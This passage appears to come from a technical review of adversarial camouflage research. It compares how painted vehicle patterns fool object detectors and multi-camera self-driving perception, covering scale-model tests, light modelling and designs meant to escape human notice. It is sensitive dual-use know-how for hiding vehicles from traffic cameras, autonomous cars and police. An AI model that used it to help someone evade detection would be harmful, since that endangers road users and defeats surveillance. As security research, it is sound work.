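| Method | Problem it addresses | YOLOv3, white-box | Faster R-CNN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | Pattern fits only one vehicle | AP50 0.20 | AP50 0.42 |
| Gradient calibration | Specks at a distance, conflicting views | AP50 0.02 | AP50 0.15 |
| GRAC | Conflicting views | AP50 0.03 | AP50 0.17 |
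| PhyCamo | Overfitting to one detector's output | 97% success | 78% success |

The GRAC row is based on the assumption that YOLOv3 was the design detector, as it was in the gradient-calibration paper, which several of the same researchers wrote. PhyCamo's success rates can't be converted to AP50.

PhyCamo's most useful result comes from testing patterns designed on four detectors against six detectors. Most other studies design only on YOLOv3. The figures are percentage success rates in simulation, and the first row shows how often each detector failed on a car with no pattern.

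| Designed on | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DETR variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 5 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| RetinaNet | 90 | 48 | 20 | 89 | 88 | 94 |
| YOLOv3 | 71 | 97 | 78 | 78 | 69 | 84 |
| YOLOv5 | 72 | 87 | 97 | 76 | 78 | 88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97 | 49 | 37 | 90 | 83 | 100 |

How well a pattern transfers between two detectors depends on which one it was designed on. A pattern designed on YOLOv5 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 76% of images, but one designed on Faster R-CNN succeeded against YOLOv5 in only 37%. Patterns transfer very well among RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, probably because these detectors usually extract features with similar networks. Testing only within that group can therefore be misleading, since a pattern designed on RetinaNet succeeds close to 90% of the time there but only about 20% of the time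 against YOLOv5.

Zhang and colleagues also wrapped a 1:64 model car, about eight centimetres long, in patterns designed on YOLOv3. PhyCamo fooled YOLOv3 in 75% of photographs and three other detectors in 69% to 80%. The paper's text gives averages of 90% for YOLOv3 and 81% for Faster R-CNN, which don't match the table these figures come from. The version of ACTIVE in this comparison reached 53% on YOLOv3, but it used ACTIVE's loss with an older renderer and without the original repainting network, so the result is better evidence about the two losses than about the complete methods. The gradient-calibration pattern, printed on a 1:24 car, also worked less well in photographs than in simulation, especially from low angles.

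### Tests by other groups

Designers have an interest in their own method doing well, so tests by others are a useful check. ACTIVE's figures held up fairly well in the gradient-calibration paper, which proposed another method and tested ACTIVE for comparison. AP50 under ACTIVE was 0.46 on Faster R-CNN (originally 0.42), 0.50 on Mask R-CNN (originally 0.45) and 0.41 on PVT (originally 0.52). The largest difference was on the white-box detector, YOLOv3, where AP50 was 0.32 instead of 0.20.

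FCA was much less effective outside its own rendering pipeline. Suryanto and colleagues found that YOLOv3's AP50 on the camouflaged car rose from 0.52 with FCA's original rendering to 0.92 when they rendered the car entirely in Unreal Engine 4, where reflections covered much of the pattern. In the same test, AP50 rose from 0.17 to 0.42 with DTA and from 0.01 to 0.07 with ACTIVE.

Camera height can change the results as much as the renderer does. In the gradient-calibration paper, FCA's AP50 on YOLOv3 averaged 0.53 over eight camera heights, but it was 0.93 with the camera level with the car and 0.03 at an elevation of 60 degrees. Even a normal car scored only 0.45 at 60 degrees. With the camera level, ACTIVE scored 0.65, about twice its average, and the new method scored 0.13, compared with an average of 0.02. A low average can therefore hide a much weaker effect at the height of a patrol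 car's camera.

In *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in CARLA with more than 20,000 car positions in its main part, and tested three patterns on three detectors. FCA lowered average precision by only 9 points on YOLOv3, 5 on YOLOv6 and 10 on Faster R-CNN. DAS did about as badly, and the best pattern, ASA, lowered it by 24, 8 and 12 points. The researchers suggested that such attacks might be approaching a limit, but the later results for ACTIVE and gradient calibration make that hard to accept. Some of the weakness may come from incomplete training, because the researchers recomputed the patterns in a single pass through the training pictures with very small steps, while FCA's designers used five passes.

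The benchmark includes a roundabout filmed from a fixed monitoring position, the view closest to a traffic camera's. The reported losses for that scene are almost identical to the overall averages for all three detectors. This looks like a copying error, so the figures are weak evidence about traffic cameras.

A re-test by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization*, shows how misleading one black-box detector can be. They put older patterns on a vehicle and rendered it from 176 directions. CAMOU's pattern cut correct detections on YOLOv5x from 88% to 4%, but on Faster R-CNN only from 99% to 98%. The pattern from Wu and colleagues' search gave the same contrast, 6% on YOLOv5x and 100% on Faster R-CNN. The published examples label the vehicle a truck, so YOLOv5x may sometimes have seen it and called it a car.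 FCA was more consistent, with correct detections between 23% and 55% on all four detectors. (The rows for DAS and DTA are identical, so at least one of them is probably wrong.)

Results in the same study also varied with the renderer. The study's own best pattern, an arrangement of existing adversarial patches, lowered correct detections by an average of 74 percentage points with a simple renderer, but by 31 points in Unreal Engine.

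### Newer detectors

ACTIVE and gradient calibration still used YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, to design their patterns, and PhyCamo used it along with three other detectors. *TACO* was the first to design a vehicle pattern specifically for YOLOv8. The closest result for newer versions comes from tests on people rather than vehicles, in which Liang, Luo and Yuan found that digitally added patches often worked against YOLO26s.

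Newer detectors may not always be harder to fool. On the toy car, YOLOv7 resisted ACTIVE better than older black-box detectors did, and YOLOv6 lost least in the 2023 benchmark. But in the re-test by Wang and colleagues, CAMOU and the search pattern fooled YOLOv5x and failed on Faster R-CNN, which is several years older.

Transformer-based detectors also seem vulnerable. In the gradient-calibration tests, AP50 fell from 0.98 to 0.06 on DETR and from 0.90 to 0.28 on PVT, although neither model had been used in the design. The tests did not include a random or ordinary pattern for comparison, which matters because random colours had a large effect on Deformable DETR in ACTIVE's test.

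The tests of ACTIVE, gradient calibration and PhyCamo did not include vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, so the results don't show whether such a model would overlook the car when asked to describe the scene.

### Several cameras at once

Many self-driving systems combine images from several cameras around the vehicle into a single bird's-eye-view (BEV) map of the surroundings, then use it to place a 3D box around each object. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents BEVCA, a pattern designed to fool such systems.

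The method puts the patterned car in CARLA and films it with six simulated cameras on another vehicle, then films the same scene without the car. The perception model turns each set of pictures into a map, and the designer adjusts the paint to make the two maps as similar as possible near the car's true position. Restricting the comparison to that area is essential, because the car takes up only about 3% of the map. When the researchers compared the whole maps, average precision on BEVFormer-base, the design model, hardly changed, falling from 0.62 to 0.61. With the restriction it fell to 0.19. (Average precision here depends on how far the predicted centre of the car is from the true one, so it isn't comparable with AP50.)

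| Pattern | BEVFormer-base, white-box | BEVFormer-small, black-box | BEVFormer-tiny, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| FCA | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ACTIVE | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| CNCA (2024) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| BEVCA | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Patterns designed for single-image detectors had little effect on the white-box model. They had more effect on models that mark which parts of the map contain vehicles. On one of these, Lift-Splat-Shoot, CNCA reduced the overlap between the marked and true vehicle areas from 0.51 to 0.31, and BEVCA reduced it to 0.25.

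The simulated test of transfer is fairly weak because all four black-box models for 3D detection were versions of BEVFormer. Lyu and colleagues also trained them further on the same 500 simulated samples, since the original models had done poorly on CARLA's images. Even so, the effect on BEVFormer-tiny was only about a third as large as on the model used to design the pattern.

The researchers then printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and filmed it with six cameras. This test included two versions of BEVDet, which builds its map differently from BEVFormer. BEVCA succeeded in 50% of cases on the white-box model, 47% on BEVFormer-small, and 64% and 42% on the two BEVDet models. CNCA, which was not designed for this kind of system, succeeded in 29% to 43%. The researchers did not film the Audi in an ordinary wrap, so some of both patterns' effect may come from covering the car in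 an unfamiliar design.

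## 2024 to 2026: modelling light, weather and printing more closely

Printing, lighting, the air and the camera all alter a pattern's colours between the designer's screen and the detector. Earlier methods ignored most of these changes or imitated them with random adjustments to the finished image. Since 2024, researchers have tried to model the changes more closely so that patterns lose less of their effect outside the simulator.

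### From the screen to the photograph

A rough formula for one pixel on the car is

$$x = g(\ell\,p + h)$$

where $p$ is the colour the printer actually produces and $\ell$ is the light falling on that point. $h$ is light that reaches the camera without taking on the film's colour, such as a reflection of the sky or the glow of fog. $g$ is the camera's own processing, which includes exposure, colour correction and compression.

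Suppose a pattern relies on a patch of brightness 0.8 beside one of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The printer produces 0.7 and 0.25. In shade, the lighting factor $\ell$ is 0.4 and a reflection adds 0.1 to both patches, so the camera receives 0.38 and 0.20. The difference has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18. The camera may then brighten the picture, which restores some contrast, or shift the colours to correct for the bluish light of the shade.

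A flat film has to stretch or fold to cover a curved bumper. This distortion doesn't change the colours, but it makes parts of the pattern larger than planned or puts them in the wrong place.

The methods below model different combinations of $\ell$, $h$, $p$ and distortion. None models a particular camera's processing. At most, they vary brightness and contrast at random, which may not capture the effects of that processing.

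### RAUCA: light and fog on the car

The neural renderer that DAS and FCA used lights the car with its own light source, regardless of the surrounding scene. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) kept this renderer to place the pattern on the 3D car and added a network that supplies the scene's lighting. As in ACTIVE, the network produces one map that multiplies the car's colours and another that is added to them, much like $\ell$ and $h$ in the formula. Unlike ACTIVE's repeating tile, RAUCA's pattern gives each part of the body its own colours.

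The training pictures covered 16 kinds of weather, which combined four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, gave these AP50 scores on YOLOv3 in simulation:

| Training pictures | Old renderer | Renderer with light maps |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Sixteen kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Varied weather helped only when the renderer could show its effect on the car. The old renderer put a brightly lit car in a dark or foggy street, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch misdirected the optimisation.

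For the physical test, the researchers stuck printed patterns on 1:12 models of an Audi e-tron. They took 432 photographs of each model at noon, in the afternoon and at night, and 120 more in fog from a smoke machine. YOLOv3's AP50 was 0.77 for the bare model, 0.23 with ACTIVE and 0.20 with RAUCA. RAUCA's advantage was largest at night, when AP50 was 0.14 with RAUCA and 0.24 with ACTIVE. In fog, which its training included, RAUCA did slightly worse than ACTIVE and DTA, though the researchers could not keep the smoke equally dense for every model.

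*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extended this method by changing the training pictures and making sure that every point of the texture received a gradient. Averaged over six detectors in simulation, AP50 was 0.20 with the old renderer, 0.09 with the light maps, and 0.08 with the gradient fix added. Training on pictures with a single kind of weather gave 0.23, the original 16 kinds gave 0.17, and the new set gave 0.08.

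The new set had fewer pictures than the original, but more daylight scenes and more varied camera positions. The simulated car's surface also resembled a sticker instead of car paint. Zhou and colleagues made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much the more realistic material contributed.

In tests on 1:12 scale model cars, with 576 photographs per pattern, the average AP50 over the same six detectors was 0.92 for the bare car and 0.45 with the new pattern. The pattern lowered the score by only 52% on the scale models, compared with 89% in simulation.

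### PAV-Camou: fitting a flat print to a curved body

Physically based renderers imitate how light behaves on real surfaces, but the ones in game engines supply no gradients. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two renderers in a method called PAV-Camou. CARLA draws the street and the parts of the car without a pattern, such as the glass and wheels. A differentiable renderer draws the patterned panels, though with simplified lighting, and a mask joins the two pictures.

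The second part of the method reduces distortion. The researchers used the 3D modelling program Maya to unfold the car's surface into a flat image by hand. They started from the centre of each panel and moved the neighbouring points until Maya showed as little stretching and compression as possible. They could then print the image flat and stick it on the car.

Unlike the other groups, Liu and colleagues ran their ablation on a printed car. They put a 1:20 scale model of a Chevrolet Impala on a turntable, filmed it from two heights and calculated the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car. They had designed the pattern on Faster R-CNN.

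| Car | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | DETR | DINO | DDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 81.8 | 62.5 | 84.1 | 80.7 | 58.0 | 78.4 |
| Random colours | 81.8 | 44.3 | 95.5 | 69.3 | 45.5 | 70.5 |
| PAV-Camou without the second renderer | 50.0 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.8 | 31.8 | 28.4 |
| PAV-Camou without careful unfolding | 45.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 47.7 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Full PAV-Camou | 9.1 | 1.1 | 70.5 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 14.8 |

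On average, the detectors found the bare car in 74% of frames and the fully patterned one in 21%. Leaving out either step raised the patterned car's detection rate to about 51%. This is the most direct evidence that more realism in the design stage makes the printed pattern more effective.

The test also includes a random pattern, which most scale-model tests lack. Random colours produced only about an eighth of the full pattern's effect, compared with roughly half in DTA's simulations. This may be because both patterns covered only some of the panels in this test.

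The sample is small, however. Every percentage in the table fits a count out of 88 frames, but one turn of the platform produced about 840, so the researchers seem to have tested only some of them. The YOLOv3 results are also hard to explain. Without either step, YOLOv3 found the car more easily with the pattern than without it, but with both steps it almost never found the car. A single print on a single model could produce such a large change by chance, and repeating the test with fresh prints would show whether it did.

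### Flexible Physical Camouflage and the non-printability score

In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) vary the light and the material inside the renderer. For each training picture, their method, FPA, randomly chooses a nearby lamp, parallel rays like the sun's, or uniform light from all directions. It also picks a light intensity between 0.2 and 5 and a reflectivity between 0.5 and 1.5. Because these settings are applied as the 3D car is rendered, a brighter lamp affects the roof and the door differently, as it would on a real car.

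FPA also uses a non-printability score, a penalty for colours that the printer can't reproduce:

$$L_{NPS} = \sum_i \min_{c \in P} \lVert t_i - c \rVert$$

$P$ is the list of printable colours and $t_i$ is the colour of texture pixel $i$. The score is the sum of each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour.

Suppose a printer can produce only grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), orange (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and dull green (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), where the numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue. A texture has two pixels. One is pure green (0, 1, 0), which is 0.54 from dull green, and the other is (0.9, 0.4, 0.3), which is 0.1 from orange. These distances add up to a score of 0.64. Most of that comes from the pure green pixel, so the optimiser will tend to make it duller unless the bright colour helps the attack more.

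Some methods calculate the penalty for unprintable colours by multiplying a pixel's distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. The product is also zero for a printable colour, but when the list of printable colours is long, it can be almost zero for an unprintable one too. For example, if a colour is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, the product is about one billionth.

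Both versions of the score treat a colour's printed appearance as fixed, although vinyl that looks orange at noon may look brown under a street lamp.

The evidence for the non-printability score is indirect. In simulation, YOLOv5's AP50 was 0.23 with the attack loss alone. Adding only the score raised it to 0.28, and adding only a smoothness penalty raised it to 0.53, but adding both lowered it to 0.09. The simulation involves no printing, so this ablation doesn't test whether the score makes the camouflage more printable. Li and colleagues do report that, without the score, colours came out brighter and lost detail in printing.

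Every FPA ablation also kept the random light and materials switched on, so their effect was not tested separately. The simulated success rate stayed between 96% and 98% as the light intensity varied from 0.5 to 5, but the test images came from the same renderer used to design the pattern. Training an image-generating network to produce the texture had a clear effect. When the texture's pixels were adjusted directly instead, YOLOv5's AP50 rose from 0.09 to 0.49.

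The physical test used a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5, an ordinary HP colour printer and 100 photographs per pattern. FPA lowered AP50 from 0.93 to 0.26 on SSD, from 0.99 to 0.32 on DETR, and from just under 1 to 0.44 on YOLOv5 and to 0.53 on Faster R-CNN.

### PGA: rebuilding the scene from photographs

All the methods described so far need a ready-made 3D model of the car, and most also use CARLA's streets. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents PGA, which can build both the car and its surroundings from photographs. In one case, PGA reconstructed a real Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan from 282 drone photographs.

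Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of partly transparent blobs that fade towards their edges. Each blob has a position, a size in each direction, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. The software first estimates a rough set of points from overlapping photographs and puts a blob at each. It then adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the photographs.

To draw a new view, it flattens every blob onto the picture as a soft spot, or "splat", and blends the spots from front to back. If a blob with brightness 0.9 and opacity 0.7 lies in front of a solid one with brightness 0.2, the pixel is

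$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

Raising the front blob's brightness by 0.1 raises the pixel's brightness by 0.07. The software can therefore calculate how each blob's colour affects a detector's score, as a mesh renderer does for points on a texture.

This freedom makes the result hard to print. A blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce shiny surfaces. But an optimiser can use this to make the same spot on a door red from the left and green from the right, which ordinary film cannot reproduce. Some blobs also lie inside the car and show through from certain angles. PGA pushes the blobs onto the surface and changes only the part of their colour that is the same from every direction.

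Before each change to the pattern, PGA also adds faint background noise that helps the detector find the car. The pattern then has to work despite the noise, which should keep it from relying on one particular street.

In simulation, the complete method had an average AP50 of 0.23 across four detectors, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for the incomplete versions. The ablation tested the consistent colours and the background noise, but did not compare splatting with a mesh. The researchers also rebuilt the test scene from CARLA pictures to make the comparison with older methods fair, so the advantage of starting from real photographs has not been measured.

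On a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5, photographed from several sides at 50 centimetres, PGA's pattern reduced AP50 from 0.86 to 0.21 on Faster R-CNN, the detector used to design it, and from 0.91 to 0.50 on YOLOv5. RAUCA's pattern reduced AP50 to 0.51 on YOLOv5, so PGA had almost no advantage over it on that detector.

### R-PGA: changing the light afterwards

A cloud built from photographs also reproduces the lighting in them. If the sun left a white highlight on the bonnet, the blobs there are white, and they stay white when the designer simulates an overcast evening.

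*R-PGA*, by some of the same researchers, models surfaces separately from lighting. Each blob has a base colour, roughness, metallic value and facing direction. The software computes the blob's appearance from these properties and a chosen lighting environment, and the optimiser changes only the base colour. Rebuilding the whole street this way failed because the photographs showed its outer parts from too few angles, so an image-editing network redraws the background to match the chosen lighting. The researchers trained this network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, so the method still relies partly on the simulator.

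R-PGA also practises more on difficult conditions. It keeps a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of viewing angle, distance and light, and chooses combination $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, a combination with a score of 0.9 comes up about 2.2 times as often as one with a score of 0.1.

With the full method, the average AP50 of six detectors in simulation was 0.07. It rose to 0.13 without relighting, 0.11 without the redrawn background and 0.10 without the extra practice, so relighting helped most. The pattern worked much less well on two more capable models, lowering DINO's AP50 only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67.

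DINO did far worse in the PAV-Camou test, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues discarded every detection with a confidence score below 0.5, a cut-off that AP50 doesn't use. At that threshold, DINO missed even the bare car in 42% of frames.

For the physical test, the researchers took about 1,200 photographs per pattern of a 1:24 Audi Q5 and used only YOLOv3, the design detector.

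| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Extended RAUCA | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The gradient-calibration pattern was nearly as good as the others in normal light but almost useless in low light. ACTIVE was about as stable as the two methods that model light explicitly, even though it was trained without varied weather. Its larger and simpler shapes may work better in poor light, but nobody has tested that.

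### How much of the improvement survives printing

Five of these physical tests include ACTIVE, so it is a convenient baseline. The table shows how far each newer method's AP50 was below ACTIVE's, in hundredths, using the same detectors in both columns.

| Method | Lead over ACTIVE in simulation | Lead over ACTIVE on a model car |
|---|---|---|
| RAUCA | 14 | 4 |
| Extended RAUCA | 14 | 5 |
| FPA | 24 | 30 |
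| PGA | 35 | 18 |
| R-PGA | 17 | 4 |

On a printed car, the lead shrank by about half or more in four of the five cases and grew only for FPA. One would expect it to grow for all five, since these methods are supposed to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. According to FPA's ablations, much of its strength comes from the way it generates textures.

The simulations and the toy-car tests used different angles, distances and weather, so printing may not be the whole reason for the decline. Still, a gain of 15 points in CARLA has tended to correspond to a gain of about 5 on a toy car. PAV-Camou's ablation shows the opposite pattern, so it is worth repeating on more cars.

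### What a 1:24 model can and cannot show

Tests on a scale model involve real ink, a real camera's processing and real light on a curved surface, all of which a simulator can only imitate. Through the same lens, a 1:24 car at 50 centimetres fills as much of the picture as a full-size car at 12 metres. A pattern that fails on the model will probably fail on a full-size car too.

Success is harder to interpret, because shrinking the car doesn't shrink its surroundings. Gravel and blades of grass look 24 times too large beside the model, and a camera focused at 50 centimetres may blur a background that would be sharp behind a real car. Fog is a bigger problem, because the share of light that gets through it is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $d$ is the distance. Smoke around the model therefore has to be 24 times as dense to have the same effect.

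A paper-covered toy also lacks vinyl's shine and real door gaps. But some errors make the toy test underestimate how well the camouflage would work on a real car. A sticker one millimetre out of place on the toy corresponds to an error of 2.4 centimetres on a car, and a professional installer could probably do better than that.

Zhou and colleagues give camera distances of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres for a model car about 40 centimetres long. These figures are probably a misprint, because a phone that close could not fit the whole car into the picture.

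The *R-PGA* photographs show the car from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, whereas a roadside camera four metres up and 12 metres away looks down at about 18 degrees. In Lou and colleagues' simulations, Faster R-CNN detected the patterned car better at the lower angle, with an AP50 of 0.21 at 20 degrees and 0.05 at 30. Researchers could match the roadside angle at any scale by lowering the camera.

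## 2024 to 2026: patterns that people do not notice

Most adversarial camouflage looks like graffiti or a coarse mosaic. A detector may miss a car painted that way, but a police officer or someone reviewing the video will probably notice it. Several research groups have therefore tried to design patterns that defeat detectors without making people suspicious.

One approach blends the car into its background, as military camouflage does. This suits a vehicle parked in a desert or forest better than a car in traffic, whose background keeps changing. The other approach makes the pattern look like ordinary car decoration, which people see but have no reason to suspect. A car decorated this way can go anywhere, but witnesses can easily describe it, and a distinctive design may help re-ID software match it.

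Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, contrast two kinds of real car wraps. Carmakers cover prototypes in dizzying patterns to hide the design, but the patterns make it obvious that something is hidden. Itasha, cars with large anime graphics, also attract attention, but people see the graphics as artistic expression.

### Asking people what looks natural

Researchers often called their patterns natural without testing the claim. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that described their attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it with human participants.

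The same researchers then showed 126 people pictures of cars in CARLA for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to rate each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural of five attacks averaged 2.77. Eye tracking showed that people gave lower ratings when they looked more at the vehicle. DAS was designed to avoid human attention, but it did not produce noticeably different eye movements from the other attacks.

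Viewing conditions alone changed the ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

The researchers also compared two automatic measures of image similarity with the human ratings. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares features inside a neural network. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS.

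Even human ratings don't measure whether people would notice the car, because the participants are already looking at it. Xie and colleagues mention that other camouflage research measures how long people take to find a hidden object. The vehicle studies below didn't do this or test whether people would notice the car in traffic or remember it later.

### Steering an image generator with a detector's score

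Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, introduced the Customizable and Natural Camouflage Attack, which uses a diffusion model to draw the pattern. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. It learns from captioned pictures, so a text prompt can guide the result. CNCA uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a publicly available model, as follows:

1. A text encoder turns a prompt, such as "yellow black graffiti", into a list of numbers.
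2. The method adds a second list, the adversarial feature, which it can adjust.
3. The diffusion model uses both lists to draw a flat texture in 20 steps.
4. A differentiable renderer puts the texture on a 3D car in a CARLA scene, and YOLOv3 scores the picture.
5. The software works out how each number in the adversarial feature affects the score, adjusts the numbers and draws a new texture.

The diffusion model itself stays fixed. Each update is

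$$F \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(F-\eta\,\nabla L,\,-\tau,\,\tau\big)$$

where $F$ is the adversarial feature, $L$ is the loss from the detector and $\eta$ is the step size. If a number goes beyond $\tau$ or $-\tau$, clipping resets it to that limit. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.5. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\eta$, which would raise the loss that the method is supposed to lower.) A small $\tau$ keeps the image close to what the prompt alone would produce.

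The researchers also rearranged the flat texture to keep neighbouring panels connected where possible, because a picture looks less natural when it is cut into many pieces. FPA, by Li and colleagues, had already learned its pattern from a diffusion model and included a loss term for concealment, but CNCA let the designer specify a style in words.

CNCA was about as effective as ACTIVE in simulation. Averaged over six detectors, AP50 was 0.50 with either method, compared with 0.68 with random colours and 0.78 with normal paint. CNCA's results also varied with the prompt, with an AP50 on YOLOv3 of 0.48 for yellow and black graffiti and 0.56 for zebra stripes.

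In an online survey, 45 people looked at pictures of each camouflage and rated how natural the vehicle looked from 1 to 5. CNCA scored 2.84, compared with 1.84 for ACTIVE and 4.68 for a normal car. It closed about a third of the gap between ACTIVE and normal paint with no loss of attack strength, but people still rated it much closer to the other attacks than to a normal car. The survey didn't include a car with non-adversarial graffiti, which would have been the fairest comparison for a pattern meant to look like decoration.

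### Does a natural look always weaken the attack?

In theory, requiring a pattern to look natural can't improve the best possible result against the detector used to design it, because the requirement only removes options. In *Diff-NAT*, Wu, Zhang and Ma examined earlier natural-looking patches and concluded that this restriction limits their strength. CNCA's test gave less clear results. The table shows the results for the graffiti prompt as Lyu and colleagues loosened the limit.

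| Limit $\tau$ | YOLOv3 AP50 | Naturalness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.52 | 1.71 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 made the attack stronger and the pattern less natural, as expected. Beyond 0.5, the pattern looked worse and also worked worse. The best pattern under a tight limit is still available under a looser one, so the optimiser had probably failed to find it. Some restriction can therefore help in practice. (These ratings come from a separate survey, which also asked how well the images fitted the prompt, so the 4.79 doesn't mean that the graffiti looked more natural than a normal car.)

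At the tightest limit, the prompt largely determined the pattern, but AP50 still fell from 0.71 with normal paint to 0.61. This drop is 40% of the largest one in the table. As with random mosaics, much of the effect may come from the unusual paint.

On a 1:12 model car, CNCA lowered AP50 from 0.71 to 0.36 on YOLOv3 and from 0.92 to 0.69 on RetinaNet, a detector not used to design the camouflage. The survey participants saw computer-generated pictures, so their ratings don't show how natural the printed car looked.

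### Copying the look of a desert or jungle

Cai, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, aimed to blend a car into a particular landscape. Neural style transfer gives one image the colours and textures of another without copying its layout. A network called VGG19 processes the style picture and produces a set of feature maps, each of which shows where one visual feature appears. The method then calculates

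$$G_{ij}=\sum_p A_{ip}A_{jp}$$

where $A_{ip}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $p$. The value is large when features $i$ and $j$ often appear together, wherever that happens. If sandy colours and fine grain occur together throughout a desert photograph, a texture that combines them gets a smaller penalty.

The researchers added this penalty to an attack on YOLOv3 much like FCA's. In simulation, they measured precision, with these results:

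| Texture | YOLOv5 | YOLOv9 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Style without the attack | 55% | 66% | 61% |
| Attack without the style | 36% | 42% | 32% |
| Both, desert style | 48% | 55% | 59% |

The desert style reduced attack strength by 12 to 27 points. On SSD, the style alone did almost as well as the full method, so computing an adversarial pattern added very little. Precision is also a poor measure of hiding because it ignores pictures in which the detector draws no box. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their test on 1:24 model cars, where they say the detector drew no box in most of the successful attacks. In that test, YOLOv5's precision fell from 88% for the bare car to 26% with the desert pattern.

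The researchers used automatic measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, to compare pictures of the patterned car with the original scene, but no people rated the patterns. In the simulated desert, the LPIPS difference was 0.128 for the normal car, 0.089 for the desert pattern and 0.093 for random noise. Random noise scored nearly as well as the desert pattern, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a person would see the car. The result was more convincing for the printed models in a desert scene, where the difference was 0.335 for the desert pattern and 0.582 for random noise. However, LPIPS agreed poorly with human judgement in the naturalness study by Li and colleagues.

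*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed set of colours to bring them closer to existing camouflage. It does not claim that they are physically stealthy, and calls for controlled studies with people to test this.

### From anime cars to background matching

*Unnoticed Yet Effective* presents UYE, a method inspired by itasha, though its patterns don't contain anime graphics. UYE first computes a base pattern that makes the car resemble, on average, many pictures of its surroundings. It then changes the pattern to draw a vision network's attention away from the car, much as DAS does. Two penalties limit these changes by keeping the pattern close to the base and favouring a high naturalness score.

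That score comes from a network trained on 5,000 ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. To check the ratings, Xie and colleagues had 20 volunteers judge pictures of seven kinds of camouflage. With detailed instructions and example pictures, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.93 with the volunteers', up from 0.60 with a plain prompt. But this correlation is based only on the average score for each kind of camouflage, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with people about individual pictures.

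In another survey, volunteers rated UYE against older methods, including DAC. DAC, from *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022), first matches a texture to the background and then attacks the detector from selected areas. The table shows AP50 averaged over Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8, Co-DETR and GroundingDINO in simulation.

| Pattern | Average AP50 | Volunteers' naturalness score |
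|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.56 | not tested |
| UYE's base pattern | 0.40 | not tested |
| UPC | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| DAC | 0.31 | 6.1 |
| FCA | 0.21 | 3.7 |
| UYE | 0.19 | 6.0 |

UYE matched FCA's attack strength and looked about as natural as DAC. Its natural look weakened the attack, though, since removing both penalties lowered AP50 further, from 0.22 to 0.12 on YOLOv8 and from 0.28 to 0.12 on Co-DETR.

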